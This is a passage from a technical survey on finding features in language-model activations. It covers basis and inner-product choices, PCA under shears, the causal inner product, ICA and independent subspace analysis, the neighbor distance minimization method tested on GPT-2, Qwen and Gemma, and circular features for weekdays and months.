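With equal blocks of size b, the share removed is (b − 1)/(d − 1). Removing a large share requires blocks so big that each would probably combine many features. A single block of 768 dimensions leaves nothing to choose, but it contains every possible activation vector and so identifies no feature. As Fel and colleagues note, reconstruction accuracy alone favours large blocks, so it can't determine the right size.

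Searching for subspaces removes the same share of the choice under superposition, where the blocks may overlap and there are more of them than would fit at right angles. Specifying a b-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes b(d − b) numbers, while specifying b separate directions of length 1 takes b(d − 1), so the share removed is again (b − 1)/(d − 1).

The data may settle the remaining choices, so the count doesn't show that they are arbitrary. In the example with A and B, the sparsity penalty determined the angle of the axes without using a subspace. But if nothing in the data or the network favours one set of 48 blocks over another, about 98% of the original freedom remains. Whether the choices are arbitrary therefore depends mainly on the criterion for choosing the subspaces, such as statistical independence, sparsity or their causal role in the network.

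### Features defined by symmetries

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) proposes a criterion for disentanglement based on how the world can change. It starts with symmetry transformations, such as moving an object or changing its colour, which leave the object's identity intact. These transformations form a group, meaning that they can be combined and undone. Some groups split into subgroups that act independently. A representation is disentangled with respect to such a split if it divides into subspaces, each changed by only one of the subgroups.

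Their main example is a grid on which one object can move horizontally or vertically and change its hue. If the object leaves the grid on one side, it comes back on the other, and the hues also form a cycle. If each cycle has N steps, a suitable representation has six dimensions, divided into three planes. Moving the object one step to the right rotates the first plane by 360/N degrees and leaves the other two unchanged. Vertical moves rotate the second plane, and changes of hue rotate the third.

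Under this definition, a feature has no fixed number of dimensions and no preferred basis. If all movements count as one subgroup, for instance, the position subspace can have any axes. The definition also determines when a feature can't be divided further. Rotations of an object in three dimensions belong in a single subspace because rotations about different axes don't act independently. Turning the object about one axis and then another gives a different result from turning it in the opposite order.

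All this depends on knowing the transformations and how to split them. Higgins and colleagues assume that a useful split is given, and they warn that a group can also split in ways that mix position and colour. On the grid, the steps in one subgroup might move the object right and advance its hue together, while those in another change only the hue. These subgroups act independently and together produce every combination of horizontal position and hue. The corresponding features are the horizontal position and the hue minus the horizontal position. We have no reason to reject the second feature on algebraic grounds alone, just as we had no reason to prefer A and B to their mixtures based on the geometry of a plane.

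The number of features can also be ambiguous, because some cycles split into smaller ones. A cycle of six steps splits into a cycle of two and a cycle of three. Higgins and colleagues suggest a cycle of four as an example, but it doesn't split into two independent cycles. They propose that an agent could find the natural split by acting in the world and observing what stays the same. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) still defines disentanglement relative to a given split. For language, even listing the transformations is harder, because few edits to a text change only one property.

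### When rotations are the wrong group

The definition by Higgins and colleagues only requires that its subspaces together span the space without overlapping, which remains true after any invertible linear map. It requires no lengths or right angles, whereas PCA and SAEs use lengths, which only rotations preserve. Whether relying on lengths is a weakness depends on which changes of coordinates leave the network's function intact.

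*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* notes that if modules read from and write to the residual stream by matrix multiplication alone, any invertible matrix A can replace the rotation Q without changing the network's output. A⁻¹ then replaces Qᵀ in the matrices that read from the stream.

Such a map can change angles. The shear that turns (x, y) into (x + y, y) leaves (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), so two perpendicular lines end up 45 degrees apart. Suppose two uncorrelated features lie along the original lines, with variances of 4 and 1. Before the shear, PCA finds both directions exactly. Afterwards, the features lie at 0 and 45 degrees, but PCA returns directions at about 13 and 103 degrees. The network computes the same function in both cases, so PCA's result still depends on the choice of coordinates, because that choice determines the lengths and angles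 PCA uses.

An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is one of many. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers should state which changes of coordinates their claims are meant to hold under. They sort common measurements by the largest set of transformations that leaves them unchanged. The table gives some examples and omits shifts of the origin.

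| Transformation | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Dimensions of subspaces and their intersections, CCA scores |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | Also angles, leading principal subspaces and linear CKA scores |
| Rotation | Also lengths, distances and the SAE's reconstruction error |

A subspace remains a subspace under any invertible map, so the claim that a feature occupies a plane doesn't depend on an inner product, although the methods for finding the plane usually do. One can adjust an SAE's encoder and decoder to match any invertible map and keep the feature values the same. But Yao and colleagues show that the map preserves the length of every possible error only if it is a rotation, so a different dictionary may have the lowest loss after a shear.

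The permitted transformations also vary within one network. An attention head compares a query vector q with a key vector k through their dot product. One can multiply every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by the inverse of Λᵀ without changing any of these products. Angles between keys can therefore vary between models that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. Two equivalent models could discard different tokens. A subspace search on key vectors that uses lengths or angles would have the same problem. (Many models also rotate queries and keys to mark each token's position, which narrows the choice of Λ but doesn't remove the problem.)

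One objection is that training produces a particular set of weights, and their geometry is a fact about the model even if other weights could compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but hold that generalising from such a fact requires first showing that it is stable across seeds and training runs. The same applies to Adam's preferred axes, which reflect how a network was trained even if its function doesn't require them.

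### What normalisation restores

Transformers don't consist of matrix multiplication alone. Before each module, most current language models divide the stream vector by its RMS, which is its length divided by √d. Apart from this constant, normalisation turns x into x/‖x‖. A rotation doesn't change the length, so

Qx/‖Qx‖ = Q(x/‖x‖)

and the following matrix can undo Q as usual. *SliceGPT* (2024), which introduced a method for compressing language models, relies on this property.

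With a general invertible matrix A, the normalised vector is Ax/‖Ax‖. The next matrix can apply A⁻¹, but the result is x/‖Ax‖ instead of x/‖x‖. The two agree for every input, up to a constant factor, only if A stretches all vectors equally, which means that A is a rotation combined with uniform scaling. The shear doesn't qualify, because it leaves the length of (1, 0) at 1 and increases that of (0, 1) to 1.41. Normalisation therefore makes the network's computation depend on the ordinary dot product, so angles in the residual stream are meaningful again.

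The original layer normalisation also subtracts the average coordinate, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *KroQuant* (2026) reports a numerical test that rotated a batch of 64-dimensional vectors before normalisation and rotated them back afterwards. This changed each number by at most 0.0000017 with RMS normalisation, but by as much as 0.92 with layer normalisation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one can rewrite a model with layer normalisation by moving the subtraction and the per-channel scales into neighbouring matrices. This leaves only the division by the RMS, and the rewritten model permits any rotation.

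However, the length that normalisation uses can be a poor measure of what matters to the network. Qiu and colleagues found that outlier channels can dominate the RMS even though their learned scales almost remove them from the next module's input. For example, an outlier channel with a standard deviation of 10 contributes 100 times as much variance to the stream as a channel with a standard deviation of 1. If its scale is 0.006, its standard deviation after scaling is only 0.06 (before the division by the RMS). A search based on variance would rank this channel far too high. Applying the scales before the search would correct this for one module, but each module has its own scales and would need a separate search.

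### The causal inner product

The choice of basis is freer at the end of the network than in the middle. After the final normalisation, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves that any invertible change to this vector leaves the predictions unchanged if the unembedding changes to match.

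Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked which inner product is appropriate there. They write the probability of the next word y after a text x as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

where λ(x) is the vector for the text and γ(y) is the unembedding vector for the word. Replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with the inverse of Aᵀ times λ(x) leaves each product unchanged. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so Park and colleagues conclude that the training objective can't identify an inner product.

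They propose to choose one by its meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. In a causal inner product, the directions of separable concepts are perpendicular. To find one without listing all such concepts, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads them to

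⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Measuring angles in this way is equivalent to whitening the vectors, that is, transforming them so that they have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations, and then using the ordinary dot product.

This inner product compensates for any invertible map, including the shear. If the vocabulary has variances of 4 and 1 along the two axes, the shear changes its covariance matrix to one with rows (5, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 1.25). The sheared features lie along (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their inner product is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so they are perpendicular again.

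But the formula still leaves d parameters to choose. An inner product on a d-dimensional space has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, and perpendicularity imposes only d(d − 1)/2 conditions. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for setting the remaining d parameters and use the simplest option.

Park and colleagues tested the inner product on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". For 26 of the concepts, the difference between the two words' vectors pointed in a similar direction from pair to pair. Most concepts' directions were nearly perpendicular to each other, but those of groups of related concepts, such as verb forms, were not. The researchers also moved the text vector λ along Cov(γ)⁻¹ times a concept's direction. After "Long live the", moving λ towards "female" made "queen" the most likely next word.

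This intervention is weaker evidence than it seems because it tests the same inner products a second time. The model's scores are linear in λ, so the change in the log-odds of "queen" over "king" is proportional to the causal inner product between the concept's direction and the difference between the two words. Other concepts stay unchanged if their directions are perpendicular to the concept's direction under the same inner product.

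Park, Choe and two colleagues later extended the framework to categories such as animals and to hierarchies in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025). Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) that whitening makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. Using the same code, they found that the directions for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although one would expect them to be opposite. They got similar results for categories of random words and for untrained unembedding vectors.

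Golechha and colleagues explain that if the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented categories will then show the predicted geometry. Real vocabularies are larger than that, they add, but two random directions in n dimensions typically have a dot product of only about 1/√n. In the model they used, Gemma 2B, n is 2,048, so the typical value is about 0.02. Perpendicular concepts count as evidence only if their dot products are clearly smaller than this.

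The objection is a strong reason not to use near-perpendicularity as evidence that a model has learned the structure of concepts. It doesn't show that the causal inner product is the wrong one, and it doesn't explain the related concepts in Llama 2 that were clearly not perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that the differences between languages in three multilingual models are largely separable under the causal inner product. That finding needs the same comparison with random directions.

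The choice of inner product can change what a search finds. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) compares SAEs trained on an unembedding matrix with and without whitening. Without whitening, the features were completely different and seemed to have no coherent meaning. The paper judges this from examples, one of which still grouped "Queen" with forms of "king", so the difference in the features is better established than the loss of meaning. Even an SAE with a fully rotation-equivariant objective can therefore find different features under a different inner product.

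The middle layers, which Park and colleagues didn't study, have no word vectors from which to calculate a covariance, so one can whiten the activations themselves instead. If an invertible map changes the activations, the whitened versions before and after differ only by a rotation, and any rotation-equivariant method finds corresponding subspaces. But whitening discards the lengths that normalisation uses, and it gives every direction the same variance. PCA then can't distinguish one subspace from another, so the search needs a criterion that uses more than variances and correlations.

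## Splitting activation space into statistically independent subspaces

A search in whitened activations has to use something other than variances and correlations, but Gaussian data have no other structure to use. The density of a whitened Gaussian distribution is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), which depends only on the length of z. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so the rotated data have the same distribution, and every statistic has the same expected value in every orthonormal basis. A statistic therefore can't be used to choose a basis. It can't be used to choose a split into subspaces either, because any two perpendicular subspaces are independent of each other.

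### The rotation problem in factor analysis

Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1930s, when they began to summarise test results by a few underlying factors. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, give the example of a long exam. Two dimensions might describe the students' answers well, and after a suitable rotation one axis might look like linguistic intelligence and the other like mathematical intelligence. But the rotation doesn't improve the fit. In 1956, Anderson and Rubin proved that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian. Statistics textbooks have since warned against reading meaning into rotated factors, though they also report that rotation often makes factors easier to interpret.

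Rohe and Zeng resolve the conflict with a theorem by Maxwell from 1860. Among distributions with independent coordinates, only the Gaussian looks the same after every rotation. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, the data therefore contain information about the axes. Varimax, the most popular rotation method, uses this information. For whitened data, it rotates the axes to maximise the sum of the fourth powers of all the coordinates. A vector of length 1 contributes 1 to this sum if it lies on an axis, but 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 if it lies halfway between two axes. The sum is therefore larger when the axes follow long streaks in the data. In a collection of 300,000 newspaper articles, such streaks were visible in plots of the principal components, and Varimax aligned the axes with them.

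For this to work, Rohe and Zeng require each factor to have a kurtosis above 3. This is the kurtosis of one factor's values over many inputs, whereas the outlier tests in the residual stream used the kurtosis of one vector's coordinates. They prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time meets the requirement. For example, a feature that is 1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 8. A rotation method may therefore be able to recover the directions of sparse features, provided that the features are also independent. Finding the best rotation is also difficult, and *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) describes it as a longstanding computational problem.

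### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) turns the same idea into a general method. It assumes that the data have the form x = As, where the entries of s are independent and non-Gaussian and A is an unknown invertible matrix. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, a review, explains that these assumptions determine the components up to their order, sign and scale. The algorithm usually has two steps:

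1. Whiten the data. The matrix that still has to be found is then orthogonal, but whitening can't determine it, because rotated white data are still white.
2. Find the orthonormal directions w₁, w₂, … that maximise the average of G(w₁·z) + G(w₂·z) + …, where z is a whitened vector and G is the assumed logarithm of a component's density.

A common choice for G is a smooth version of −|u|, which favours components that are usually close to zero. Neither step uses the neuron axes, so the objective is rotation-equivariant. The whitening also makes it compensate for any other invertible map.

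Independence requires more than a lack of correlation. Hyvärinen illustrates this with four equally likely points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The coordinates are uncorrelated, but if the first is 1, the second must be 0, so they are not independent. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each new coordinate is either 0.71 or −0.71, and all four combinations are equally likely, so the new coordinates are independent.

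This is awkward if the original axes carry two features, A and B, only one of which is active at a time. Independence then favours two mixtures of A and B. Using −|u| for G favours the original axes instead, as an SAE's sparsity penalty does. So two reasonable criteria that don't refer to neurons can favour different directions in the same plane. One solution is to keep A and B together in the plane and look for independence only between this plane and the rest of the space.

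In its basic form, ICA also assumes as many components as dimensions, so it can't give each feature its own direction under superposition.

### Independent subspaces

Independent subspace analysis replaces the single directions of ICA with blocks. Let the rows of Wⱼ be an orthonormal basis of the j-th subspace, with all the subspaces perpendicular to each other. The method maximises the average over all inputs of

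G(‖W₁z‖) + G(‖W₂z‖) + …

Each term in the objective depends only on the length of the data's projection onto a subspace, so the objective can determine the subspaces but not the basis within each one, which can be rotated without changing the objective's value.

The objective can still distinguish between groupings. With G(u) = −u, the best subspaces are those for which the projections of the activations have the smallest total length. For the vector (3, 4, 0, 0), the total is 5 if the first two coordinates form one block and the last two form another. If the first and third coordinates form a block instead, the lengths are 3 and 4, for a total of 7. The objective therefore groups coordinates that tend to be large on the same inputs.

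Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, applied this principle to photographs of natural scenes. Earlier work had shown that maximising the independence of single filters produces small oriented edge detectors that resemble simple cells in the visual cortex. When Hyvärinen and Hoyer instead made the lengths of projections onto subspaces as independent as possible, they found features like complex cells, which respond to an edge or stripe of a given orientation even if it shifts slightly.

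The circle from the previous section explains how the length of a projection can stay the same under such shifts. If a subspace contains two striped filters whose patterns are a quarter of a cycle apart, moving the stripes in an image changes both responses, but the projection moves around a circle, so its length doesn't change.

But independence doesn't always determine the subspaces. If two subspaces each contain a Gaussian coordinate that is independent of everything else, and the two coordinates have equal variance, rotating them into each other leaves the distribution unchanged. Independence then can't determine which direction belongs to which subspace, just as it can't determine the axes of Gaussian factors with equal variance. Someone also has to choose how many dimensions each subspace has.

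### Neighbor distance minimization

A newer method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), searches for independent subspaces in language models and sets their sizes during the search. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) base it on the idea that a model has variables, such as the current word or the topic, each of which takes one value at a time. The possible values of a variable form a group of mutually exclusive features, which can share dimensions without much interference because they are never active together. Features from different groups are often active together, so a model can reduce interference by keeping the groups perpendicular.

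The method uses only activation vectors, without labels:

1. It multiplies each vector h by an orthogonal matrix R, which starts as the identity, and cuts the result into blocks of equal size.
2. For each block, it finds the other vector in a large sample whose entries in that block are closest.
3. It adjusts R by gradient descent to shorten these distances, while keeping R orthogonal.
4. At regular intervals, it estimates the mutual information between every two blocks, which measures how much one reveals about the other. It divides the estimate by their combined number of dimensions and merges the pairs with the highest values above a threshold.
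5. It stops when no pair exceeds the threshold.

R minimises the sum over blocks of the average distance between a point and its nearest neighbour within the block. To see why this might find the right split, suppose that the x–y plane carries one group of features and the z axis another. Only one feature in the plane is active at a time, so the projections onto the plane lie on a few lines. If we group x with z instead, the projections fill an area, because the two groups vary independently. Ten thousand points scattered uniformly at random along a line of length 1 are typically about 0.00005 from their nearest neighbours. In a square with sides of 1, the distance is about 0.005, a hundred times as far.

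Huang and Hahn also connect the loss with total correlation, a measure of dependence between several blocks:

total correlation = sum of the blocks' entropies − entropy of the whole vector

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Rotating a vector doesn't change its entropy, so a rotation that lowers the blocks' total entropy must make the blocks less dependent on each other. One can estimate entropy from the distances between nearest neighbours, since shorter distances mean lower entropy. The independence argument would justify the method even if features don't form strictly exclusive groups.

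The connection is only approximate, and Huang and Hahn call it heuristic. The entropy estimate uses the logarithm of each distance, while NDM adds up the distances themselves, which makes the loss sensitive to scale. For example, four independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviations of 4, 4, 1 and 1 can be divided into two pairs, and every such split has a total correlation of zero. But with many data points, the typical distance in a pair is proportional to the square root of the product of its standard deviations. Pairing coordinates with equal standard deviations gives 4 + 1 = 5, and pairing each 4 with a 1 gives 2 + 2 = 4. The second split therefore has the lower NDM loss, although the pairs are independent in both. Whitening the activations first would remove this difference, but it would also discard the lengths that the network's normalisation uses.

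### A toy model with known groups

In a toy model, researchers can compare the subspaces they find with the true ones. Huang and Hahn used a design that Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced in 2022, in which a small network compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. They gave the network 12 dimensions and 40 features, split into two groups of 20. On each input, each group had a 75% chance of having one active feature and otherwise had none. As expected, after training, directions within a group overlapped, directions from different groups were perpendicular, and each group occupied five dimensions.

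NDM started with six blocks of two dimensions, and each block responded to only one of the groups before any merging. It then merged them into two blocks of six dimensions, one for each group, which is correct apart from the two spare dimensions. In a similar network with four groups, the normalised mutual information was about 0.5 between blocks from the same group and below 0.03 between blocks from different groups, so the threshold was easy to set.

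The correct split was harder to find in larger toy models. With 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 features in 64, the final split was close to the true one, but some blocks mixed features from different groups. Huang and Hahn traced most of these errors to the search for R, which often got stuck. They took two blocks with large losses and mixed them with a random rotation so that the search could start again there. This helped less as the models grew.

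When each group in the toy networks was inactive on 75% of inputs, features from different groups were rarely active together and their directions were no longer quite perpendicular. When the network with four groups had 10 dimensions instead of 12, two of the groups overlapped. Whether the subspaces are perpendicular thus depends on how often features occur together and how many dimensions the network has, but NDM always assumes that they are.

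### Known circuits in GPT-2 Small

Nobody knows the true subspaces of a real language model, so Huang and Hahn used two behaviours of GPT-2 Small whose circuits other researchers had already traced. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The earlier work shows which layer holds a particular piece of information, such as the starting year, and at which word.

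To locate that information, the researchers ran the model on a second text in which it was different, for example with 1701 as the starting year. They copied the contents of one block from the second run into the first and measured how much the model's answer changed. (Such patching can mislead, because it may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.) After doing this for each block, they calculated the Gini coefficient of the effects, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes:

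G = (sum of |Δₛ − Δₜ| over all pairs of blocks s and t) / (2S × sum of all Δₛ)

Here Δₛ is the effect of block s, S is the number of blocks, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. G is 0 if all blocks have the same effect. If one of 13 blocks has the whole effect, G is 12/13, or 0.92. A block could have a large effect just because it is very large or contains most of the variance, so Huang and Hahn also calculated G after dividing each effect by the block's number of dimensions and by its variance.

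The table shows the average of the three versions. The stored axes, the random rotation and the principal components all used NDM's block sizes, and the principal components with the largest variance went into the smallest blocks. The fourth method grouped an SAE's directions into clusters and built perpendicular blocks from those clusters.

| Information | Stored axes | Random rotation | Principal components | SAE clusters | NDM |
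|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous word | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The repeated name | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Starting year | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

For the starting year, replacing one block of 64 dimensions reduced the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, and no other block reduced it by more than about 5. Huang and Hahn judged from examples like this that a coefficient above 0.6 shows satisfactory concentration. NDM fell short of this threshold for the position of the repeated name in layer 8, where it scored only slightly higher than the SAE clusters.

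The average of 0.71 is also the best from 24 combinations of settings, which Huang and Hahn compared on these same five tests. The others scored between 0.52 and 0.71. Even the lowest score was well above those of the stored axes and the principal components, but slightly below that of the best SAE clusters, which they also selected from several versions.

They then looked for texts with similar activations in a given subspace to work out what information it carries. In layer 4, NDM had found eleven subspaces. One carried the previous word, one the position in the text, one the topic, and one seemed to register repeated words. Five carried slightly different information about the last few words, and two had no clear interpretation. In layer 9, four of thirteen were unclear. These descriptions rest on human judgement of examples, but the subspace for the previous word also had by far the largest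 effect in the corresponding patching test.

### Why the stored axes did no better than random ones

GPT-2's stored axes scored 0.21 on average, the same as a random rotation. This suggests that none of the five pieces of information sits in a run of neighbouring coordinates of the residual stream. The result does not rule out a privileged basis, because the comparison tests blocks of neighbouring coordinates, and the order of the coordinates is arbitrary.

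A variable could be perfectly aligned with the stored axes and still produce a low Gini coefficient. Suppose it occupied exactly 64 of the 768 axes, scattered at random. A block of 64 consecutive coordinates would contain only about five of them, so the effect would be spread over all the blocks. A fairer test would let NDM reorder the coordinates without rotating them, once starting from the stored axes and once from a random rotation. If the stored axes allowed a better grouping than the rotated ones, that would be evidence of alignment.

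The tie is therefore compatible with de Varda and colleagues' finding that single stored axes carry slightly more information about features than random ones. It is also compatible with outlier channels, since a few extreme coordinates may carry none of the information these tests measure. The random score comes from a single rotation of one small model, so the comparison could have missed a slight advantage for the stored axes.

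Huang and Hahn got a different result with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model. Simply cutting its stored coordinates into blocks produced many nearly independent subspaces, as measured by mutual information. They call the model's original basis "quite special" but didn't investigate the cause.

### Memory and context in two larger models

No comparably detailed circuits exist for Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Huang and Hahn instead gave these models text that contradicted what they had learned in training. For example, one text states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later breaks off after "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can answer "Physics" from its training or "Literature" from the text.

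A second version of each text replaced both occurrences of the name with an invented one, so the model had no stored facts about it. A third replaced only the first occurrence, so the model could no longer match the name to the false claim. The researchers copied activations from these versions into the original run, one subspace at a time, for 552 prizewinners in Qwen and 719 in Gemma.

Without intervention, Qwen followed the text about 60% of the time. Copying one 256-dimensional subspace from the version without memory raised this to 100%. Copying the same subspace from the version without usable context left the share of answers from memory unchanged. A 64-dimensional subspace affected only the use of context. Gemma also had subspaces that strongly affected the use of either memory or context and had almost no effect on the other. With the stored axes, random axes or principal components,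 a block that affected one usually affected the other too.

So NDM can separate two mechanisms that blocks on these other axes leave mixed. But the subspaces may not contain the memory or the context itself. Huang and Hahn caution that a subspace might instead carry the name the model uses to look up a fact, or a signal that the name has occurred before. They also tried several thresholds for each model and reported the best one.

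### What counts as one variable

If a model never represents a car and a cat on the same input, NDM may for that reason put them in one subspace, as two values of a variable such as "object". Knowing when the two features occur isn't enough to tell whether later layers read that variable as a whole or use the features separately.

Features that usually occur together cause a similar problem. Huang and Hahn note that a city's country and continent have high mutual information, so their method might merge the two into one subspace, but a model could use the country in one circuit and the continent in another. Independence is a property of the data passing through the network, so a split based on it need not match how the network uses its activations.

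The choice of text matters for the same reason. The best average was 0.71 when the researchers collected GPT-2's activations from MiniPile, their original choice, but 0.61 when they used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. The MiniPile average may be higher because its texts are more varied. The network was the same in both cases, so at least part of the difference in the subspaces must come from the sample.

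NDM also requires its subspaces to be perpendicular, which limits how many variables it can find. The subspaces divide up GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and each has at least 32, so NDM can find at most 24 variables per layer. In the best run, it found between 11 and 13. If a model fits in more variables than NDM has subspaces by storing them in overlapping subspaces, as the crowded toy network did, some of NDM's subspaces have to combine several variables.

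### Settings and starting points

Several of the method's settings affect its results, and there is no obvious way to choose them. Euclidean distance worked better than cosine similarity in the toy models. In GPT-2, the two were about equal when the method looked for neighbours in a small sample, but Euclidean distance did better with the largest sample, at 0.71 compared to 0.65 or 0.68.

The merging threshold determines how many variables a layer appears to have. With the largest sample and the longer training schedule, a threshold of 0.02 gave nine subspaces in each of the four layers, while 0.05 gave 12 to 15. The Gini coefficient barely helps to choose between thresholds, since it was 0.71 at both 0.04 and 0.05.

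A subspace search should not depend on the choice of coordinates, but NDM's result might. Although its loss is rotation-equivariant, its search starts from the identity matrix, so the first blocks consist of neighbouring stored coordinates. If the residual stream were rotated, the search would start from different blocks and might get stuck at a different answer.

Huang and Hahn tried a variant that repeatedly splits the space in two and report that the starting point "matters a lot". Starting with the first quarter of the coordinates in one block and the rest in the other should be equivalent to starting with the last quarter in that block, but the results were quite different. They suspect that the stored axes are special here as well.

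ICA has the same weakness. Hyvärinen notes that most ICA algorithms can get stuck in local optima, and recommends running them from many starting points and on resampled data, then trusting the components that recur. The comparisons for NDM in GPT-2 vary the settings but not the starting rotation, so they don't show whether its subspaces would recur too. Running NDM repeatedly from the stored axes and from random rotations would also show how much the stored axes influence the outcome.

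Huang and Hahn say the coarse partition is a limitation. NDM starts with blocks of 32 dimensions in GPT-2 and can only merge them, so a variable with few values, such as the sentiment of a text, never gets its own subspace. A weekday circle needs only two dimensions and would share its block with thirty other dimensions. NDM could in principle start with smaller blocks, but the researchers lacked the computing power to explore this. The splitting variant can produce smaller subspaces and arranges them in a tree, where a broad subspace for the current word might divide into one for the word itself and one for facts about it. In preliminary tests, this variant took longer to train and did no better than merging.

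## Sparse dictionaries built from subspaces

If subspaces have to be perpendicular, as in NDM, the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small can fit at most 384 planes. In a model with thousands of multi-dimensional features, the subspaces have to overlap, just as directions have to overlap in a model with more one-dimensional features than dimensions.

Overlapping subspaces can work because few features are active on any one input. For example, a four-dimensional space contains the three planes made up of the points (p, q, 0, 0), (0, 0, p, q) and (p, q, p, q). Any two of these planes meet only at the origin, so if we know which two are active, the activation vector determines the point in each. An orthogonal partition has room for only two planes in total. Fel and colleagues point out that only the active subspaces have to fit in the space at once, so the number of active features times their dimension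 must not exceed the dimension of the whole space.

The vector alone doesn't always determine which planes are active. The point (1, 0, 1, 0) lies in the third plane, but it is also the sum of (1, 0, 0, 0) from the first and (0, 0, 1, 0) from the second. A method that favors fewer active subspaces would choose the third plane. An SAE favors fewer active directions, and the methods in this section extend this sparsity to subspaces.

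### Irreducible features

A search for subspaces needs a way to distinguish one two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features that happen to share a plane. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a statistical criterion. They look only at inputs on which the feature is active and call it reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

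- The parts are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The distribution is a mixture of two pieces that don't overlap, and b is always zero in one of them.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into independent parts or a mixture. The latitude and longitude of a place are roughly independent, so they form a reducible feature. If a model gives each breed of dog its own perpendicular direction, the breeds form a mixture, which is also reducible. A circle is irreducible because one coordinate always determines the size of the other, however we turn the axes.

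The criterion covers every rotation of the subspace, so it doesn't depend on the basis used to describe it. It also separates some features that NDM might group. For example, Engels and colleagues would count a car and a cat that never occur together as two features.

Real activations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line (or a hyperplane, in more than two dimensions). An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

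Under their multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum of sparse, irreducible features, and a model has many more of these features than dimensions. The features' subspaces only have to be nearly perpendicular, meaning that the dot product between a direction in one and a direction in another never exceeds some small δ. In the four-dimensional example, δ would have to be 0.71 for the first and third planes, but a space with hundreds of dimensions can fit far more nearly perpendicular subspaces.

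### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping the directions of an ordinary SAE. This can work because an SAE with only two directions for a circle would need both of them for most points. Its sparsity penalty favours a larger number of directions around the circle, so that one or a few are enough for each point. Neighbouring directions are then similar, and one can find the group as follows:

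1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every two dictionary directions, and link those that exceed a threshold.
2. Treat each connected set of directions as a cluster. (The researchers also used spectral clustering, a more elaborate method.)
3. Rebuild the activation vectors from one cluster at a time, leaving out all other directions.
4. Look for irreducible shapes in the results, either by eye or with the two indices.

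In layer 7 of GPT-2, this revealed separate clusters for weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components of its cluster. The first component measured intensity, and the circle widened as intensity increased, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

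To test whether models use these circles, the researchers asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so a model can arrange weekdays in a circle without being able to calculate with them.

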